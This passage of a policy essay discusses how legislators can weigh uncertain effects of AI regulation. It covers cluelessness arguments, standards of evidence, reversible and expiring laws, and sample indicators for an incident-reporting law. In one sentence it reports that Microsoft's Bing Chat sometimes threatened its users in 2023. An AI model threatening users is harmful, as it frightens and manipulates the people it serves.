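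Greaves considers whether, in such cases, we should hold a set of probabilities instead of a single one. In the earlier estimate of the reporting law, reasonable people put the chance that companies would close their fault-finding teams anywhere from 5 to 60 per cent. At 5 per cent, the law would be expected to prevent 4.9 accidents, and at 60 per cent, to cause 3.4. Under a lenient rule that Greaves discusses, a choice is permissible unless some alternative is better under every probability in the set, so a legislator could vote either way. Under a stricter rule, a choice is permissible only if no alternative is better under any of them, so voting either way would be wrong.

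Neither rule helps a legislator choose, but research could. The turning point in the sensitivity analysis was a probability of about 37 per cent, so if a study ruled out all higher probabilities, the law would be the better choice at any that remained.

### Whether known effects are a guide to unknown ones

Some people answer DiGiovanni by saying that our judgement only has to be slightly better than chance. People can forecast some political events a year or two ahead. If that skill extends even weakly to more distant effects, we should follow our best guess.

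DiGiovanni does not think it makes sense to say that one plan is slightly better than another in expectation here. Nobody has checked people's guesses against all the consequences of a policy, so we have no direct evidence that the guesses are better than chance. Skill at forecasting a year or two ahead is weak evidence that they are. We have to weigh that evidence against people's tendency to think of some kinds of effects more than others, and against a history of discoveries that reversed earlier judgements. He thinks any way of weighing these is arbitrary.

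Others think DiGiovanni demands too much. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* distinguishes difficult questions from those on which nobody could form a reasonable judgement, however carefully they investigated. Examples of difficult questions don't show that reasonable judgement is impossible. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* objects to his premise that we may prefer a plan only if we expect that a far better-informed version of ourselves would prefer it. The essay points out that we can form this expectation indirectly. For example, a patient who knows nothing about a drug's chemistry can still expect a better-informed person to approve of it because it did well in trials. But no trials measure the effects of policies on the distant future, so this reply helps most with nearer outcomes.

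*A case for ignoring unawareness* recommends giving more weight to arguments that are simple and robust. The argument that companies will fix a fault once they hear about it is simpler than most predictions about what a later government will do with the reports. But some backfire arguments are simple too. Landowners cut down pines because protected woodpeckers cost them money, and one sentence is also enough to explain why companies might stop looking for faults.

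How far DiGiovanni's argument applies depends on the outcome in question. He is writing about people who want to improve the total consequences for everyone, for ever. A legislator who wants fewer serious AI accidents over ten years has a much easier question, and will get some feedback on the answer. Wiblin told Karnofsky something similar. He said that, looking back in 20 to 50 years, he would be about 60 per cent confident that work on alignment and security had done more good than harm, if it had any effect. Karnofsky mostly agreed that a narrower aim justifies more confidence, but he thinks most people enter AI safety with a broader one.

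Even a policy meant to prevent extinction can have a fairly narrow aim. Someone who wants to stop AI from killing people alive today doesn't need to know how civilisation will turn out in a million years.

### The unknown effects of doing nothing

If unknown effects prevent us from saying that passing a law is good, they also prevent us from saying that rejecting it is good. DiGiovanni's argument applies to any pair of choices, so it doesn't support the status quo. A critic who says "we can't know what this law will do" has to explain why we know more about what will happen without it, as the reversal test also requires.

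A critic can sometimes predict what will happen without a new policy. If a town has had the same parking rules for thirty years, people know roughly what another year of them will be like. The results of leaving AI companies alone are harder to predict, because they depend on what the companies do with models that nobody has built yet.

Greaves describes people who give little or nothing to charity because they want more confidence that their money will do good. That is understandable as a way of avoiding regret, but keeping the money has long-run effects too. If they have no idea whether giving is better for the world in the long run, they have no idea whether keeping the money is better either. They need another reason to keep it, such as wanting to spend it themselves, which may be a perfectly good reason. Similarly, a government that can't tell whether a law would do good or harm can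 reject it because its costs are certain, but it should give that reason and not claim to be avoiding a risk.

### How much evidence to demand

Many politicians and investors want stronger evidence before governments restrict AI. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that governments should keep their existing rules until they understand AI's *marginal risk*, the danger it adds beyond existing computer systems. Governor Newsom also called for rules based on empirical evidence when he vetoed SB 1047. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes both men and argues that waiting can make the evidence harder to get.

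One problem with waiting for public evidence is that governments then depend on companies to volunteer facts that may count against them. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the decisions that had led to it, though such a report could have helped other researchers.

Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to insult a group of people, and researchers can easily check whether it does. The same model may still describe that group in subtly worse terms, which is much harder to detect. Past safety is a poor guide to rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it, and Casper and colleagues think those successes encouraged engineers to neglect warnings.

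Casper and colleagues also compare today's calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's. They point out that five of the seventeen people who wrote a prominent call for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose links to companies that regulation might affect. This is a good reason to check their claims. The comparison with tobacco is weaker, since we remember that industry's demand for evidence because smoking turned out to be deadly.

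Casado is right to ask how much risk AI adds. A rule against something people can already do with ordinary software would achieve little, and comparing AI with existing systems is one way to identify such rules. But he doesn't explain who would collect the evidence, most of which AI companies hold, or how much would be enough. Without a threshold, opponents can always ask for more.

Casper and colleagues propose different standards of evidence for two kinds of rules. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do with their systems, and *process* rules limit how they go about it. In food law, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring companies to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, since these produce the missing evidence. Their fifteen goals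 for process rules include registering the largest models, assessing their risks, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents.

This distinction is sensible, but Casper and colleagues go too far when they call the downside of some process rules practically negligible. Their own evidence suggests a downside, since they quote legal advice that warns companies against writing down dangers because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. They conclude that governments should make companies document dangers. That works if the law requires companies to look for dangers, not merely to report the ones they already know about. A reporting duty is therefore safer when companies must also assess risks regularly and let outsiders do their own assessments.

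### Rules that officials can revise

A government that is unsure whether a law will help or backfire can try to limit the harm a backfire would do. Suppose a law would prevent ten accidents over ten years if it works and cause ten if it backfires. If the law is permanent, it needs a better than 50 per cent chance of working to be justified. If officials will notice a backfire after two years and repeal the law, they risk only two accidents, and a 17 per cent chance of working is enough. If they would repeal a harmful law only half the time, the required chance rises to 38 per cent. So the benefit of making a law reversible depends heavily on whether officials can recognise failure and will act on it.

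A government can begin by gathering evidence through the process rules that Casper and colleagues recommend. These rules fail when companies can avoid producing the evidence or can decide for themselves what counts as an incident. They can also produce harmful information, such as a record of unfixed faults. Some companies fear that reports will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy should not need protection from information. But evidence can mislead people, especially when one dramatic incident gets more attention than a hundred ordinary ones.

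The government could introduce the rule in stages, applying it to a few companies first and comparing them with the rest. Those companies may behave unusually well while they are being watched, and the others may change their behaviour before the rule reaches them. A trial is also nearly useless for measuring rare disasters directly. If serious accidents happen once every ten years on average, a two-year trial has an 82 per cent chance of seeing none. If the rule doubles the rate, the chance is still 67 per cent. Officials therefore have to measure something more common, such as the number of faults that companies miss.

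**Setting an expiry date.** A bad law can stay in force because legislators are too busy to repeal it. If it has an expiry date, it ends unless they renew it. But a good law may then lapse for the same reason, or companies may do the minimum and wait for it to end. An expiry date is especially risky for a cap on training, because companies could start using their idle computing power as soon as the cap ended. Some harms also outlast the law that caused them. Ending the law will not recover stolen files, and a company may take years to rebuild a team that it closed.

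If supporters and critics agree beforehand on what would show that a law had backfired, neither side can change its standard after seeing the results. But companies may learn to make the chosen measure look good while safety gets worse. The measure may also be ambiguous. If reported incidents fall by half, companies may have become safer or may have stopped looking for incidents.

Karnofsky has an objection to all of these. Wiblin suggested to him that we could develop policies for both concentrating and spreading power over AI, and choose between them later, when we know which danger is greater. Karnofsky replied that giving a government an option is not neutral, because nobody knows who will be in power when the government uses it, or whether they will share the aims of those who created it.

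Giving a future government options to change a policy can do harm. A law that lets an agency impose "further measures as needed" creates a power that a future government might use to favour its friends. Even an expiry date gives legislators a chance to replace a careful law with a worse one. This objection to options is much weaker when the law limits them, for example to keeping the rule, correcting a named fault or repealing it. A later legislature can still pass whatever it likes, but it could have done that without the option.

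### An example for the incident-reporting law

Suppose the law requiring AI companies to report serious incidents within three days takes effect in January 2028. An independent evaluator measures companies' behaviour throughout 2027 to provide a baseline. The law includes the following table. The levels are illustrative.

| Feared side effect | Indicator | Level that triggers revision | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
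| Companies search less for faults | Staff hours and computing power spent on searching | 20% below 2027 | January 2029 |
| Engineers stop writing down suspicions | Share of incidents that outsiders find first | A rise from 20% to 30% | January 2029 |
| Staff write reports when they could be fixing faults | Median time taken to fix a serious fault | 25% above 2027 | July 2028 |
| Criminals steal files on unfixed faults | Thefts, and test attacks by hired security experts | One theft, or one successful test attack | Every six months, and after any theft |
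| Companies stop publishing incidents voluntarily | Incidents that companies publish without being obliged to | 50% below 2027 | January 2029 |
| Officials use the reports for other purposes | The agency's log of who reads the files | Any use that the law forbids | Every January |

Setting the trigger at 20 per cent gives legislators time to correct the problem before the law does more harm than good. On the earlier figures, that happens only once companies give up about 37 per cent of their searching, assuming the harm grows in proportion to the searching they give up.

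The law should also specify how it will change if it backfires. If companies search less for faults, it could require a minimum amount of searching and waive penalties for faults they find and report themselves. If criminals steal files, the agency could stop collecting technical details of a fault until the company has fixed it. Legislators will find it easier to agree on these changes in 2027, before anyone knows which side is wrong.

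Chance alone will sometimes set off a trigger. Suppose there are 50 incidents a year, outsiders normally find 20 per cent of them first, and the trigger is set at 30 per cent. Even if nothing has changed, the share will reach 30 per cent in about 6 per cent of years. If the true share has doubled to 40 per cent, the trigger will be set off about 95 per cent of the time. With only ten incidents a year, the same trigger would give far more false alarms, so the evaluator would need to combine several years or choose a more common event.

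The evaluator must also measure the law's benefit, because side effects alone cannot show whether the law has backfired. Companies could record which faults they fixed after reading another company's report. To estimate how many faults companies miss, outside researchers could search a random tenth of their old records each year. If the researchers found one serious missed fault in 2027 and three in 2028, companies probably missed about 20 more in total in 2028. That increase would cancel the benefit if reports had led companies to fix 20 equally serious faults. But if the average number found were still one a year, researchers would find three or more in about 8 per cent of years by chance, so they should search more records before anyone repeals the law.

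This last measure partly answers DiGiovanni, because it would detect side effects that nobody had listed if they led companies to miss more faults. It would not detect side effects that caused other kinds of harm or appeared only after the reviews had ended.
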